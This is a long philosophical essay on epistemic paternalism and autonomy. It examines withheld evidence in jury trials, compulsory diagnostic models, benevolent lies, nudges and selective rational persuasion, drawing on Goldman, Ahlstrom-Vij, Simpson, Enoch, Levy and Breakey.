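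Legal scholars Allen, Pardo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* that evidence law aims only at minimal rationality. They dispute the long-standing view that it pursues accuracy by maximising rationality, partly through paternalism towards jurors. If they are right, the law of evidence is a weaker precedent for epistemic paternalism than Goldman supposed. But Goldman could still be right that jurors sometimes judge better with less evidence, which would be enough to refute the principle.

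Even so, the principle concerns only what is best "from a purely epistemic point of view". Jackson separates the question of whether an interference improves someone's beliefs from the question of whether it is justified all things considered. Goldman's argument mainly addresses the first question, so a juror could accept the argument and still ask whether the judge had wronged her.

The judge would have good answers that the viewer's friend lacks. Goldman points out that the rules mainly benefit defendants, not jurors, so a juror who complains about the withheld convictions is objecting to a rule that protects someone else from an unjust verdict. Bernal and Axtell (2020) also suggest, in *Epistemic Paternalism*, that people who accept the role of juror consent to having some information withheld, although Pritchard describes the rules as operating without jurors' consent. A summoned juror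 has hardly volunteered, but she can know that the rules exist, and anyone can read them, whereas the friend's plan would probably fail if the viewer knew about it.

### The limits Goldman accepts

Goldman knew that Scanlon's principle seemed to rule out epistemic paternalism, since it barred the state from restricting speech to protect people from false beliefs. According to Bernal and Axtell, he disputes Scanlon's appeal to autonomy and holds that such protection can be legitimate. But he accepts that its legitimacy depends on the status and power of whoever controls the information, how far the control extends and the rights of citizens.

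These limits help explain why the jury is such a favourable case. A judge applies published rules to one question for the length of one trial, and a curious juror can look up the defendant's record afterwards. A ministry that filtered the news on the same grounds need not have any of these limits.

The third limit helps Scanlon's side more than it may seem to, because if citizens' rights restrict epistemic paternalism, we can't say when it's legitimate until we know whether those rights include control over their own inquiries. Goldman's examples show that such control can lead people into error, but they don't settle whether people have a right to it.

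Goldman says someone may interfere only if we have grounds for regarding them as an expert. Croce thinks expertise isn't enough. He imagines Joseph, a young mathematician, whose supervisor tells him to work through a famous problem as if nobody had solved it, so that he will fully understand the solution. A week later the supervisor forgets her advice, sees him struggling and tells him the answer. She is a brilliant mathematician and means to help, but she ruins the exercise. Croce concludes that a good interferer needs different intellectual virtues from a good researcher, particularly the ability to notice what the other person needs.

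### Why people don't correct themselves

Even if some interference is harmless, it may seem unnecessary, since people who care about the truth could learn about their biases and correct for them. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that they mostly won't. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are prone to biases that lead them to false beliefs.
2. They also overestimate how well they reason. Each person can see why others should take intellectual advice and use reasoning aids, but thinks that he himself is an exception.
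3. So giving people advice and reasoning aids won't reliably correct their biases, because those who need the help tend not to use it.
4. So improving people's beliefs sometimes requires interfering with their inquiries without their consent.

One of his examples is medical diagnosis. A prediction model is a formula that uses a few facts about a patient to estimate, for instance, how likely she is to have a certain disease. Suppose a model is more accurate than most doctors. A doctor who is free to ignore it will be tempted to do so whenever he thinks his patient is an exception, and an overconfident doctor will think this too often. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Esoteric Reliabilism* cites evidence that even a commitment to forming beliefs reliably can make people second-guess methods that work better than their own judgement. A health department might therefore require doctors to collect the facts the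 model uses and base their diagnoses on its results.

In his dissertation, *On Epistemic Agency* (2010), he had already argued that bias and overconfidence give us a pro tanto reason to make people use methods shown to increase their reliability. He also discusses replacing some group deliberation with prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen and the prices serve as forecasts. He thinks people are often better off with less information, fewer methods to choose from and less time spent reflecting.

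The third claim doesn't establish the fourth. If each doctor thinks his colleagues need the model, they might all vote to make it compulsory, and those who voted for the rule would have consented to it. People who are overconfident about themselves can still be realistic about others, which is often enough to get them to support a general rule. So the argument shows that optional aids will often fail, but not that outsiders have to impose a solution.

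The people who design the interference are human too, so they are probably also biased and overconfident. An official who is sure she knows what the public should hear may be making the same mistake as the doctor who is sure he can outperform the model. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore needs a test for justified interference that doesn't rely on the interferer's confidence.

### Two conditions for justified interference

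He offers two conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient:

- The burden-of-proof condition: the would-be interferers can make a case, from the available evidence, that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit" from this form of interference compared with the relevant alternatives.
- The alignment condition: their epistemic reasons for interfering are aligned with their non-epistemic reasons. The non-epistemic reasons may also favour interfering, or they may be silent, but they may not count against it.

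Taken literally, the burden-of-proof condition is very demanding. If each of 100 doctors independently has a 99 per cent chance of diagnosing better with the compulsory model, the chance that all of them will is only about 37 per cent. A hospital can't easily solve this by exempting the few who are better than the model, because overconfident doctors will all think they belong to that group. If the condition requires only that each doctor is very likely to benefit, the hospital can meet it, but will probably make a few excellent doctors less accurate.

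The condition also requires a comparison with alternatives, so the viewer's friend would need evidence that distracting him works better than warning him about his weakness for deep voices. Private individuals rarely have such statistics, but Croce would allow them to rely on other strong reasons for expecting the person to benefit, as when a parent hides a history book full of jokes and invented facts from children who would believe it. This is sensible for parents, but it weakens the protection against overconfidence, since a friend with a strong opinion can easily believe he has good reasons for it.

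The alignment condition has the advantage that nobody has to weigh accuracy against money, health or kindness. They only have to know whether each consideration counts for or against interfering. But if the viewer's say over his own inquiry gives his friend any reason not to interfere, as Enoch thinks it does, her reasons aren't aligned. Ahlstrom-Vij grants that interfering might still be justified, because strong epistemic reasons can outweigh a weak reason against it. However, someone would then have to do the weighing that the condition was supposed to avoid.

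### Does interference violate autonomy?

It is therefore important for Ahlstrom-Vij to show that autonomy doesn't count against the practices he defends. He argues that they don't violate personal autonomy. In *On the Viability of Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), he separately considers whether they violate a specifically epistemic kind of autonomy and whether that would be a reason against them.

Part of his answer, as Bernal and Axtell summarise it, is that these practices are meant to create an environment in which people can more easily form their beliefs and desires "in an informed manner". A person who decides on the basis of errors does not govern herself well, so a rule that spares her those errors may help her to do so. He also thinks Scanlon's theory deals with governments that stop citizens from expressing themselves, and that a compulsory diagnostic model has little in common with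 such censorship. He finds no conflict between interference that meets his two conditions and Joel Feinberg's and Joseph Raz's accounts of autonomy.

Ahlstrom-Vij is right that restricting someone's freedom needn't make her less autonomous in every sense. A doctor who has to use the model may serve her own deepest commitment, getting her patients' diagnoses right. In Enoch's terms, the rule can promote her non-alienation. But it still limits her sovereignty, because someone else has decided which method she uses. It's also doubtful that Feinberg's view supports Ahlstrom-Vij, since Kitsik bases her defence of sovereignty over belief on Feinberg's idea of a personal territory. Ahlstrom-Vij could reply that Feinberg was describing control over one's body, but he would then need to explain why the mind is different.

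According to Croce, defenders of epistemic paternalism have two other replies. Emma Bullock's is that sovereignty has only pro tanto value, and Pritchard's is that a small violation now may give a person more autonomy later. Unlike Ahlstrom-Vij's answer, either reply involves conceding that the person loses something through the interference. Bullock herself criticizes epistemic paternalism, arguing in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that its defenders face a dilemma over why better beliefs are valuable.

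### Simpson's library

All of this assumes that a well-informed outsider can tell what would improve someone's inquiry. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that outsiders can do so in the courtroom and similar situations. For example, a teacher who suspects a student paid someone to write his essay might ask a colleague to look at the evidence, but not mention how defensive the student became when she raised her suspicions. The colleague could easily misread that detail and may judge better without it. Simpson doubts that we can learn much about the rest of life from such cases.

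He begins by assuming, as Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij do, that a true belief benefits people epistemically only if it bears on something that interests them. He illustrates this by telling his readers that 60,817 people watched a certain Australian football match in 1998, a fact they now know but that leaves most of them no better off.

Suppose you overhear a woman in a library saying that she wants to read about the Vietnam War. You know the subject well and notice that one of the few books on it is unreliable, so you hide it in your bag until she has gone. This may not help her, even though you know what she wants, because people's interests change as they read. She may become curious about the battles her father fought in, or about war photography or French colonial architecture, and the unreliable book might have been the best place to start on one of these. What counts as success in her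 inquiry changes with her interests, and you can't keep track of those changes without talking to her.

A further difficulty comes from the philosopher Jane Friedman's work on the norms of inquiry, which are norms for how to answer a question. A person has limited time and attention, which she can use to look for new evidence, review what she already knows so that she doesn't forget it, or work out what follows from it. All three can give her true beliefs and understanding, but they compete, and it is usually not obvious which she should do next. Simpson thinks this depends partly on the person's temperament and state of mind, which she typically knows better than anyone else. Someone who presents her with a new fact pushes her towards one kind of work and away from the others, even if the fact is important.

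Saying that some subjects ought to interest everybody doesn't help much. Simpson grants for the sake of argument that people should have taken an interest in Covid-19. But it would be absurd to conclude that they should have studied it whenever they weren't busy surviving. If they could reasonably do other things too, an outsider still has to know how the subject fits into the rest of a particular person's thinking.

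Simpson's alternative is to help people while letting them guide the inquiry. A chess coach knows much more than his pupil about how to become a grandmaster. He can suggest that she study openings or endgames, or do puzzles if she is too tired to take in anything new. But she may know which of these will work today, so he will usually teach her more if he asks. Good schoolteachers do something similar when they let a class follow a digression. Simpson therefore objects when defenders of paternalism cite education as a precedent. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that telling students that all drugs are bad might leave them with more accurate beliefs than a complicated account of the risks would. Simpson wonders how many people now have false beliefs about marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers because their schools tried something like this. Both recognise that this is an empirical question,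 and neither settles it.

### Beyond the courtroom

Simpson's argument is weakest where someone has fixed the question in advance. Jurors have to decide whether the defendant is guilty as charged, and the trial isn't the place to pursue other questions that interest them. A doctor deciding whether a patient has pneumonia is in much the same position, so the argument gives little reason to oppose Ahlstrom-Vij's compulsory models. It's much stronger against controlling what the public reads about climate change or medicine, because millions of readers come to these subjects with different questions.

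Joshi adds a problem that can arise even when the question is fixed. A person's evidence about one subject affects her reasoning about others, so interfering with one belief can have what Joshi calls epistemic spillovers. Suppose officials hide a few misleading studies that suggest a safe drug is dangerous. The public then correctly believes that the drug is safe, but overestimates how often studies of that kind agree. When a similar study of another drug appears, people trust it too much. To be justified, the officials would have to foresee these effects, and Joshi thinks people rarely know enough to do so. This problem is also smaller with jurors, because the evidence a judge excludes concerns one defendant and seldom matters to them after the trial.

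Simpson recognises that nobody can consult every social media user who believes a conspiracy theory. He suggests studying what such people are looking for and presenting accurate information in a way that meets them halfway, though he admits that this may be wildly optimistic. It also isn't quite consultation, because it involves studying people without giving them a say, as an advertising agency does with its audience.

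He accepts that outsiders can sometimes learn what an inquirer needs without asking her, and that consulting her may backfire if she is drawn to misleading information. He doesn't think his argument refutes Ahlstrom-Vij, since the burden-of-proof condition already forbids interference that isn't likely to work. But he gives a reason to think that interference will meet the condition less often than its defenders expect.

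Simpson's argument protects the viewer only to a limited extent, because it is about what works. He thinks people should respect epistemic autonomy because inquirers usually learn more that way, and he says explicitly that he isn't treating it as a constraint on the pursuit of epistemic goods. The viewer's friend has known him for years and understands his weakness for deep voices better than he does. She might still be wrong about why he wants to watch. He may already oppose the court plan and be curious how its supporters defend it, in which case she has spoiled his inquiry for nothing. But if she has read him correctly, he has no complaint against her under Simpson's argument.

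## Withheld evidence, deception and nudges

Even if the friend has judged the viewer perfectly, he could still object that she asked him to dinner instead of arguing with him about the presenter. She could also have avoided the argument by telling him that the programme was off that night, handing him a constitutional lawyer's article just before it began, or setting his television to start on another channel. Any of these might leave him with the same belief about the court plan, but they reduce his control over how he forms it in different ways, and some reduce it very little.

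### Hiding evidence

The viewer's friend takes away his say over one source when she keeps him from watching the programme. He can still weigh everything else he hears in his own way, and nobody has told him anything false. If he finds out what she did, he can watch the repeat.

The loss is greater when a person doesn't know anything is missing. A reader who finds the library shut can try another one, but the viewer doesn't know there is anything to look for. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a man who fears his wife may attempt suicide and hides the sleeping pills without saying anything. On many views he deceives her, because he stops her from finding out that there are pills in the house. Hiding evidence can also mislead people because they draw conclusions from what they haven't come across. If the viewer follows the news closely and never hears a decent argument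 for the court plan, he may reasonably conclude that there isn't one. Once his friend starts filtering what he hears, he can't tell that this conclusion is no longer safe.

Failing to volunteer evidence usually isn't interference. If the friend has read a clever defence of the plan and doesn't mention it, the viewer is no worse off than before. But she does interfere if she blocks evidence he was about to get, or if she keeps quiet when he is relying on her to speak, as patients rely on their doctors to mention side effects.

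### The patient who would rather not know

People can also interfere with someone's inquiry by telling her the truth. In Jackson's example of the unwanted diagnosis, a woman whose mother died of an untreatable, inherited brain disease has told her doctor that she never wants to know whether she will get it. A test he ordered for another reason shows that she will, and he tells her because he thinks people are better off with the truth.

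In most respects the doctor has left her control intact or even increased it. She has more evidence than before, she can weigh it as she likes, and she can plan her life around it. But she no longer gets to decide whether to look into the question at all. Unlike someone who can still look for evidence that was hidden from her, she can't undo this loss, because she can't unlearn a diagnosis. So control over one's beliefs can't simply mean having plenty of good evidence, since then the doctor would only have increased her control.

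There is good reason to inform a patient who has to choose between surgery and drugs. *Informed consent autonomy false beliefs and ignorance* (2024) notes the widely accepted view that competent patients should give informed consent to their treatment, and a patient who won't hear her diagnosis can hardly do that. But this woman has no treatment to choose, so a critic who says that a self-governing person faces the facts can't appeal to informed consent in her case. Even a patient who does have a choice could ask her doctor to make it for her and still keep the final say. The woman's wish not to know would carry less weight if her adult son needed the result to decide whether to have children, but then the doctor would be telling her for her son's sake and not for her own good.

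This wish is harder to respect than it sounds, because a doctor who has just seen a bad result can't ask the patient whether she would want to hear bad news without giving it away. He has to ask every patient before the test, including those who turn out to be healthy.

### Lies for someone's own good

Hill (2012), in *Autonomy and benevolent lies*, asks what is wrong with a lie that breaks no promise and that nobody expects to do any harm. If the answer is that people have a duty to tell the truth, he wants to know why they would have one when a lie seems likely to do more good. *A Time to Lie* (2011) summarises Hill's answer, which is that respecting people's autonomy involves giving them a realistic picture of their situation, however bleak, and letting them decide what to do about it. On this view, we should tell people the truth even when it will hurt them more than a lie, especially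 if they ask for it directly.

This fits one of Stokke's examples. A doctor wants her patient to sleep and exercise more, so she says that the patient will almost certainly go blind otherwise, though she knows the risk is tiny. The patient makes her own decision, but she bases it on a claim that the doctor made up to influence her.

In another of Stokke's examples, the police tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, when his death was slow and painful. This case is harder because none of her decisions seems to depend on how he died. Stokke suggests that the lie may still interfere with her autonomy, in the broader sense of governing her own life, because it distorts her view of that life.

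She wanted to know how her husband died, so she sensibly asked the people who had been there, and the officers gave her a false answer. If they had said they would rather not go into it, she would have known there was something to find out and could have decided whether to press them. Instead, she thinks she has her answer and stops asking. She can still reason well, but she now starts from a false belief about how he died.

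The officers could have achieved the same thing with a misleading truth, such as "Most people in crashes like this feel nothing." In *Lying To Our Children*, Millum (2024) argues that all forms of deception impede autonomy and doubts that the difference between lying and misleading matters much. In his example, Ana says she works for a cancer charity and immediately asks Bernardo for a donation, which she plans to spend on a holiday. She never says the money is for the charity, but she has still substituted her judgement for his about what to do with his money.

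Conversely, some lies don't affect anyone's beliefs. Stokke imagines Alan, who asks his boss, Burt, for a cigarette break. Burt thinks Alan would be better off not smoking and says there's no time, although both know there's plenty. Alan goes without his cigarette, but he isn't deceived. A claim to control one's own beliefs is therefore a ground for objecting to benevolent deception, whether or not it involves a lie, but not to a lie like Burt's.

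Some deception still seems harmless. *Respectful Lying* (2016) defends lying to a person when the truth would undermine her choices and the lie gets her what she would reasonably see herself as having most reason to choose. One example is a lie that gets someone to her own surprise party. Millum describes a man who asks a friend before a job interview whether he looks nervous. The friend thinks he does but says nobody would notice. This may not betray the man's trust if he relies on the friend to say what he needs to hear. *A Time to Lie* also proposes revising Hill's view to permit some benevolent lies, after considering a case in which the right information to give a man isn't what he asked for.

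The party and interview examples are convincing because the liar knows the other person well and can be fairly sure she would approve. The party guest will also learn the truth within hours. But widows differ on whether they would want comfort or the truth, and the police have known this one for only ten minutes. If they guess wrong, she may never find out that there was a choice to make.

Millum adds a limit that a defender of epistemic autonomy should accept: a claim to control one's own beliefs isn't a claim to the truth about everything one is curious about. In Millum's example, someone at a group dinner asks Ajay about his sexuality. Ajay is gay but hasn't told many people, and if he says nothing, the others will draw their own conclusions. Millum thinks that Ajay may lie, because his sexuality is his own business. The widow's case is different, because how her husband died is clearly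 her business.

### Choosing what comes first

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. Either way, the patient learns the same fact and has the same options, and nobody has deceived her. But the wording, like the order of the facts, may affect how much weight she gives the risk.

If the surgeon picks the wording that will get the patient to agree, he is using a quirk of her mind that she didn't choose and may not know about. She loses some of her say over how much each fact counts. She can recover it more easily than the widow can recover the truth, because she already has the information she needs, but she has to think of working out that if 90 survive, ten don't.

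The surgeon also has an excuse that the police lack, which is that he has to put it one way or the other.

### Enoch on what a nudge takes away

Nudges raise the same difficulty. A nudge is a change in how things are presented that predictably shifts people's responses without force or loss of options. In Enoch's examples, an employer enrols staff in a decent pension scheme unless they opt out, and a cafeteria owner puts the salads at eye level and the chips lower down. He thinks most people sense that nudging offends against autonomy, and he tries to draw out this intuition with the example of a couple choosing a holiday. One partner knows that the other gives way more easily after a good meal, and so raises the subject only after dinner. Enoch asks what we would think of a relationship in which almost every interaction went like this.

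It is hard to say what the offence is. The employer doesn't threaten anyone or remove an option, and he can be completely open about what he is doing. Enoch's distinction between sovereignty (having the last word) and non-alienation (staying true to one's commitments) doesn't seem to help at first. He imagines that he keeps kosher and takes this seriously, but sometimes gives in to bacon. The cafeteria owner knows that people tend to pick what is at eye level and always puts the bacon somewhere else, and Enoch doesn't take any. He had the last word, because he could have reached for the bacon just as easily, and he did what his deep commitments required. So the owner has damaged neither his sovereignty nor his non-alienation, but something still seems to be missing.

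Enoch finds it using an analogy from the theory of knowledge. A skilled archer can shoot well and still hit the bullseye by luck, for instance if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot was skilful, but it didn't succeed because of the archer's skill. Some philosophers think knowledge has the same structure. Suppose a woman looks at a usually reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has good reason for her belief about the time, and the belief is true, but she doesn't know the time, because she was right by luck and not through her ability to tell the time.

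Enoch thinks full autonomy has this structure too. A choice is fully autonomous only if it fits the person's deep commitments because she had the last word. When Enoch resists bacon at eye level, we can explain his choice by saying that it was up to him and he keeps kosher. When the owner has moved the bacon, that explanation leaves out the owner's important role. Enoch still has the last word and still keeps to his commitments, but his having the last word explains why he keeps to them only partly, if at all.

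Every choice has many causes, so Enoch needs to say why the owner's plan matters more than the temperature in the cafeteria. He replies that he means "because" in the sense we use in explanations, and good explanations pick out some causes and ignore others. We explain a fire by the match, not the oxygen, and we wouldn't explain Enoch's lunch by his parents' meeting 55 years ago.

Explanations can also be partial, which suits Enoch's account because autonomy comes in degrees. If hardly anyone leaves the default pension, the default explains almost everything about how much people save, but their own say explains more as more of them leave. In one of Enoch's cases, an employer gives her staff good reasons to save more, but speaks in a deep voice because she knows that people trust one. She partly persuades them and partly nudges them, and their choice is less autonomous than it would have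 been without the voice.

The account has the odd consequence that the owner could apparently help Enoch be more autonomous by putting the bacon right in front of him, since resisting temptation unaided would be a fuller achievement. Enoch again answers that autonomy is a by-product and not something to aim at. He adds that other reasons, including ones based on his own autonomy, can easily outweigh any reason to tempt him.

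His account is about choices, but it also applies to belief. The man who has resolved to check medical claims, but is easily excited by a miracle supplement, is an example. This time, instead of blocking websites, his daughter sets his browser to open on a reliable medical site, where he reads that the supplement is useless and believes it. He made the final judgment himself, and his belief meets his own standards, but it does so because his daughter changed his settings, not because he kept his resolution.

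He does seem to *know* that the supplement is useless, since he read good evidence and understood it. So a nudge can reduce someone's autonomy without depriving him of knowledge. A defender of nudging might reply to Enoch that people get most of their knowledge with a lot of help, as when a visitor to a city asks a passer-by for directions, and that if help doesn't undermine knowledge, it is unclear why it should undermine autonomy. The best answer is that the visitor decided to ask, while the man with the supplement didn't decide to let his daughter choose what he would read first.

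### Levy on nudges as reasons

Neil Levy, who would drop the ideal of intellectual autonomy, thinks critics and defenders of nudging are both wrong to assume that nudges bypass people's reasoning. In his view, a mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if it is fast or unconscious.

Levy tests this on an example that seems to count against his view. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a small advantage. In Australia, where people have to vote and number every candidate, some number them from top to bottom, and by one estimate this "donkey vote" makes up 0.7 per cent of the total. Australian officials draw the order by lot, so a candidate's place on the list is no reason to vote for her. But Levy thinks the voters are responding out of a sensible habit that goes wrong here. When people put one option first, they are often recommending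 it, and it is reasonable to take recommendations seriously. Likewise, an employer who makes a certain pension the default is implicitly recommending it to his staff.

Levy reads an experiment by Scott Aberegg, Edward Haponik and Peter Terry in the same way. They asked lung specialists about a patient, and 54 per cent said they would order a CT scan. They told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan but it hadn't taken place yet, and only 29 per cent cancelled it. The experimenters blamed a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy points out that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one.

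If Levy is right, nudges can give people bad reasons, just as arguments can. Setting a bad default does this, much as lying does, and replacing it with a good default gives people a better reason. So people who refuse to change a bad default because they want to protect autonomy may be damaging autonomy.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy describes "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, an official might get a news channel that sceptics trust to report a finding, so that the sceptics don't dismiss it and become more set in their view. Levy considers the objection that this exploits something non-rational, because evidence has the same weight whoever reports it. Geoff Keeling raised a concern about autonomy, and Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten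 autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances.

Levy's account works best when people can tell that somebody is making a recommendation. The lung specialists knew that someone had judged the scan worth ordering, so they could consider how good that judgement was likely to be. A diner who takes the salad at eye level may not realise that anyone is advising him, so he can't ask whether the adviser knows much about nutrition or is trying to use up old lettuce.

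### A figure at the top of the page

Suppose the editor of a public agency's web page about climate change can put the 97 per cent consensus among climate scientists in large type at the top, or in the ninth paragraph. Imagine that 60 readers in 100 accept the consensus when the figure is in the ninth paragraph, and 75 when it is at the top.

The figure itself is evidence, and on Enoch's account there is nothing wrong with giving people information. If someone tells him that a dish contains bacon and he avoids it for that reason, they haven't violated his autonomy, because they gave him something to reason with instead of bypassing his reasoning. But he adds that the way someone delivers information can still be a nudge. So whether presenting the figure violated the 15 extra readers' autonomy depends on why they changed their minds.

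They may never have reached the ninth paragraph. In that case the editor gave them good evidence they would otherwise have missed, and they based their belief on it. Levy seems right about these readers. Enoch could say that the editor influenced which evidence they saw, but anyone who tells a friend something interesting does the same.

Alternatively, they may have read the figure in both versions and given it more weight when it was large and came first. Levy would say that they reasonably took its position as a sign that the editor thought it important. That was reasonable if editors generally put the best evidence first. But suppose another editor gives the same prominence to a worthless petition against the consensus, and it works just as well on the same readers. Then the layout influences them whether or not the evidence is any good, and they believe the truth because the first editor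 was honest, not because of their own judgement. Levy could rightly reply that this happens whenever people trust testimony. The difference, again, is that people who trust a witness normally know they are doing so.

Levy and Enoch therefore disagree less than they seem to. Levy asks whether the readers respond sensibly, while Enoch asks what explains the beliefs they reach. Both can be right, since an editor can rely on sensible readers to respond as she predicts. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) makes this point about nudging in general. A nudged person can reason well, which is why designers can count on her to guide herself to *their* ends. The loss is small with the consensus figure, because the readers also get a good reason that they can understand and check.

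### Does it help to tell people?

The editor could add a note saying that she put the figure first because readers who see it early are more likely to accept it. Enoch discusses a similar case, in which a cafeteria posts a sign at the entrance explaining that the salads are at eye level and the plates are small, and that customers can find the chips just below and take two plates if they like. He thinks this reduces the loss of autonomy, since a customer's decision to go in now helps explain why she ate salad. But some loss remains, because she would be even more autonomous if she chose the salad for good reasons without a nudge. He also thinks that nudges people know about and consent to are often not wrong in any way.

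On Levy's view, the note spells out a recommendation that the layout already implied. The note is still worth adding, provided it isn't in small print that nobody reads, because readers can then ask why the agency wants them to believe this. It won't necessarily cancel the effect of the layout. People who know that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still see one as longer, but they no longer believe that it is.

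Disclosure helps much less with other kinds of interference. The police can't deceive the widow if they tell her they are lying. If the viewer's friend admits that she wants to keep him away from the programme, her plan becomes a request, which he can refuse. The doctor who reveals the unwanted diagnosis hides nothing. Even if he announced his plan and his reasons in advance, the patient would have the same complaint once he went ahead.

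### No neutral layout

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* (2008) began most of this debate, argue that nobody can avoid influencing choices. The bacon and the consensus figure both have to be put somewhere. An editor who moves the figure to the ninth paragraph to avoid influencing readers still influences them, because fewer will accept the consensus.

Enoch agrees that there is no neutral starting point, but he thinks intentions matter. A cafeteria owner who puts the bacon out of the way for no particular reason affects Enoch's lunch just as much as one who does it to keep him kosher, yet only the second seems to interfere much with his autonomy. Enoch thinks this is because the second owner's plan is a salient part of why he didn't take the bacon, whereas accidental placement is usually just background. He admits that salience is a complicated notion. It is also a slightly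 disappointing basis for the distinction, because the food is in the same place either way.

A better explanation is based on what the designer would do if circumstances changed. Suppose two editors both put the consensus figure first. One thinks it is the most useful fact for a newcomer. The other tried several layouts and kept the one that persuaded the most readers of the agency's view. Their pages are identical today, but if a test next month showed that a photograph of a starving polar bear persuades more people than the figure does, only the second editor would replace the figure with the photograph. To the extent that her methods work, her readers will believe what she has decided they should believe. Nobody has that kind of power over the readers of a page that is badly arranged by accident.

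So the editor has to choose some layout, but she doesn't have to choose it to make readers believe a particular thing. Levy is right that a careless layout can leave readers worse informed, and she can try to make sure that they notice and understand the best evidence on the page. If the evidence is overwhelming, she may end up with much the same page as a colleague who only wants agreement. But if a reader understands everything and still isn't convinced, only the colleague will think that the page has failed.

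The argument from unavoidable influence doesn't excuse the police, who could have declined to give details, or the viewer's friend, who could have left him alone with his television.

Enoch thinks nudging always falls short of an ideal, but that we don't owe it to everyone to meet that ideal, so he doesn't conclude that nudging is always wrong, even pro tanto. A nudge wrongs someone when the nudger's relationship with her includes a duty not to influence her in that way. People usually owe their partners at least not to bypass their reasoning entirely, though they may smile when they bring up the holiday. Enoch leaves open whether and when a state owes its citizens something similar. The same reasoning applies to the dinner invitation. The friend knows about the viewer's weakness for deep voices because they are close, and that closeness is also why he could expect her to tell him what she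 thought of the presenter. He would have much less to complain about if a stranger had happened to keep him talking on the doorstep until the programme was over.

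## When giving good reasons can still be an intrusion

If the viewer's friend had told him why the presenter was wrong about the courts, she would have avoided almost every objection so far. Critics of lies, nudges and hidden evidence usually recommend rational persuasion instead, which means trying to change a belief by offering reasons, arguments or evidence. Mill did too. As Cholbi (2016) notes, he rules out compelling people to behave in desirable ways but allows reasoning with, persuading and entreating them.

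The usual explanation is that persuasion leaves the hearer free to examine the argument, compare it with what she already knows and reject it. In his dissertation *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) adds that persuading someone can show respect. A manipulator cares only about the result, while a persuader wants the other person to change her mind because she appreciates the reasons.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rationally persuading someone can still be pro tanto wrong. On their account, you rationally persuade someone if you intentionally change her mind only by giving her genuine reasons, and she changes it because she recognises those reasons. If you ring someone to explain that her old phone is insecure, and she decides to replace it because the call sounds bad, you haven't rationally persuaded her. When rational persuasion is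 wrong, something other than the giving of reasons makes it wrong, and giving reasons doesn't cancel that wrong.

Suppose Ines, a nurse in Lisbon, has a job offer in Norway and plans to take it. Her friend Rui thinks she is making a mistake and wants to talk her out of it. Everything he plans to say is true and relevant: the winters are dark, the rents are high, and she doesn't speak the language. He won't threaten to end the friendship or use any tricks.

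### Leaving out the other side

Rui also knows that six nurses from Ines's hospital have made the same move and that five of them are delighted. He doesn't mention them because he thinks this would mislead her, as all five went with their partners and she would be going alone.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a speaker tries to persuade a listener of a conclusion the speaker sincerely believes is true and justified, but deliberately leaves out a true piece of information because the listener might count it as evidence against that conclusion. The listener also has no compelling reason to expect the omission. In Breakey's example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is talking with Bob about abortion and avoids certain facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him.

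Rui could wrong Ines in this way even though a friend who said nothing would leave her knowing even less. To explain why, Breakey draws on B. J. Diggs, who observed in 1964 that someone who sets out to persuade takes on more responsibility than someone who only offers advice. Persuaders usually present themselves as giving a thorough and honest case, because that makes them more convincing. Ines will therefore assume that Rui has told her the important things he knows, and she may stop asking, whereas a friend's silence would give her no reason to stop.

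Breakey thinks rational manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy in several ways. Rui is giving Ines only one side without her agreement, and his plan works only if she doesn't realise it. He also decides for her how much the five nurses matter. He could have told her about them and pointed out that they had partners with them, and she might have replied that she has always made friends more easily on her own. If she stays in Lisbon because of what he left out, the decision is less fully hers. Her new belief is also fragile, because if she happened to meet one of the five, she could lose both the belief and her trust in Rui.

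Breakey uses the point about whose decision it is against Ahlstrom-Vij, who cited Joseph Raz's view that paternalism doesn't interfere with autonomy in matters that everyone regards as merely a means to something else. Ahlstrom-Vij applied this to jurors and medical researchers, who want true beliefs for the sake of good verdicts and safe drugs. Breakey replies that whether paternalism interferes with a person's autonomy depends on how she herself values her inquiry. He accepts that jurors may just want to get the answer right, but many people also care about thinking things through for themselves, and Ines could easily feel that way about leaving her country.

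Leaving things out is often innocent. Nobody has time to say everything, and Breakey allows speakers to put what they consider the best evidence first. People expect one-sided arguments from salespeople, politicians and anyone who is obviously trying to win a quarrel. He finds mixed cases harder. If you need a car and your best friend sells them, you may expect the friendship to come before the sales pitch. He also exempts a speaker who leaves out a red herring just to keep the discussion on track. That speaker and the manipulator might say the same things, but they would probably respond differently to a question. If Ines asks whether anyone from the hospital has moved to Norway, a friend who was only saving time will tell her.

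Mitchell and Douglas describe a more extreme case. Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it is normally open at this hour, that the current time falls within the opening hours on the sign in the window, and that nobody he has spoken to today mentioned a closure. Every statement is true, and each would normally be good evidence. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) gives the milder example of a historian who claims to be setting out the plain facts but selects the ones that flatter his favourite figure. McKenna thinks the historian is clearly being manipulative, even though he may also be engaging in rational persuasion.

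Selective argument is the most convincing challenge to the common view because it appeals to the same reason people had for favoring persuasion. Persuasion is supposed to let the hearer judge for herself, and she can't judge what the speaker has kept from her. But this objection applies only to incomplete arguments, so a defender of the common view can accept it and say that persuaders ought to be candid.

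### Reasons nobody asked for

Now suppose Rui is completely candid and mentions the five happy nurses. But he rings Ines an hour after she gets the offer, before she has had a chance to think about it, and goes through his case point by point.

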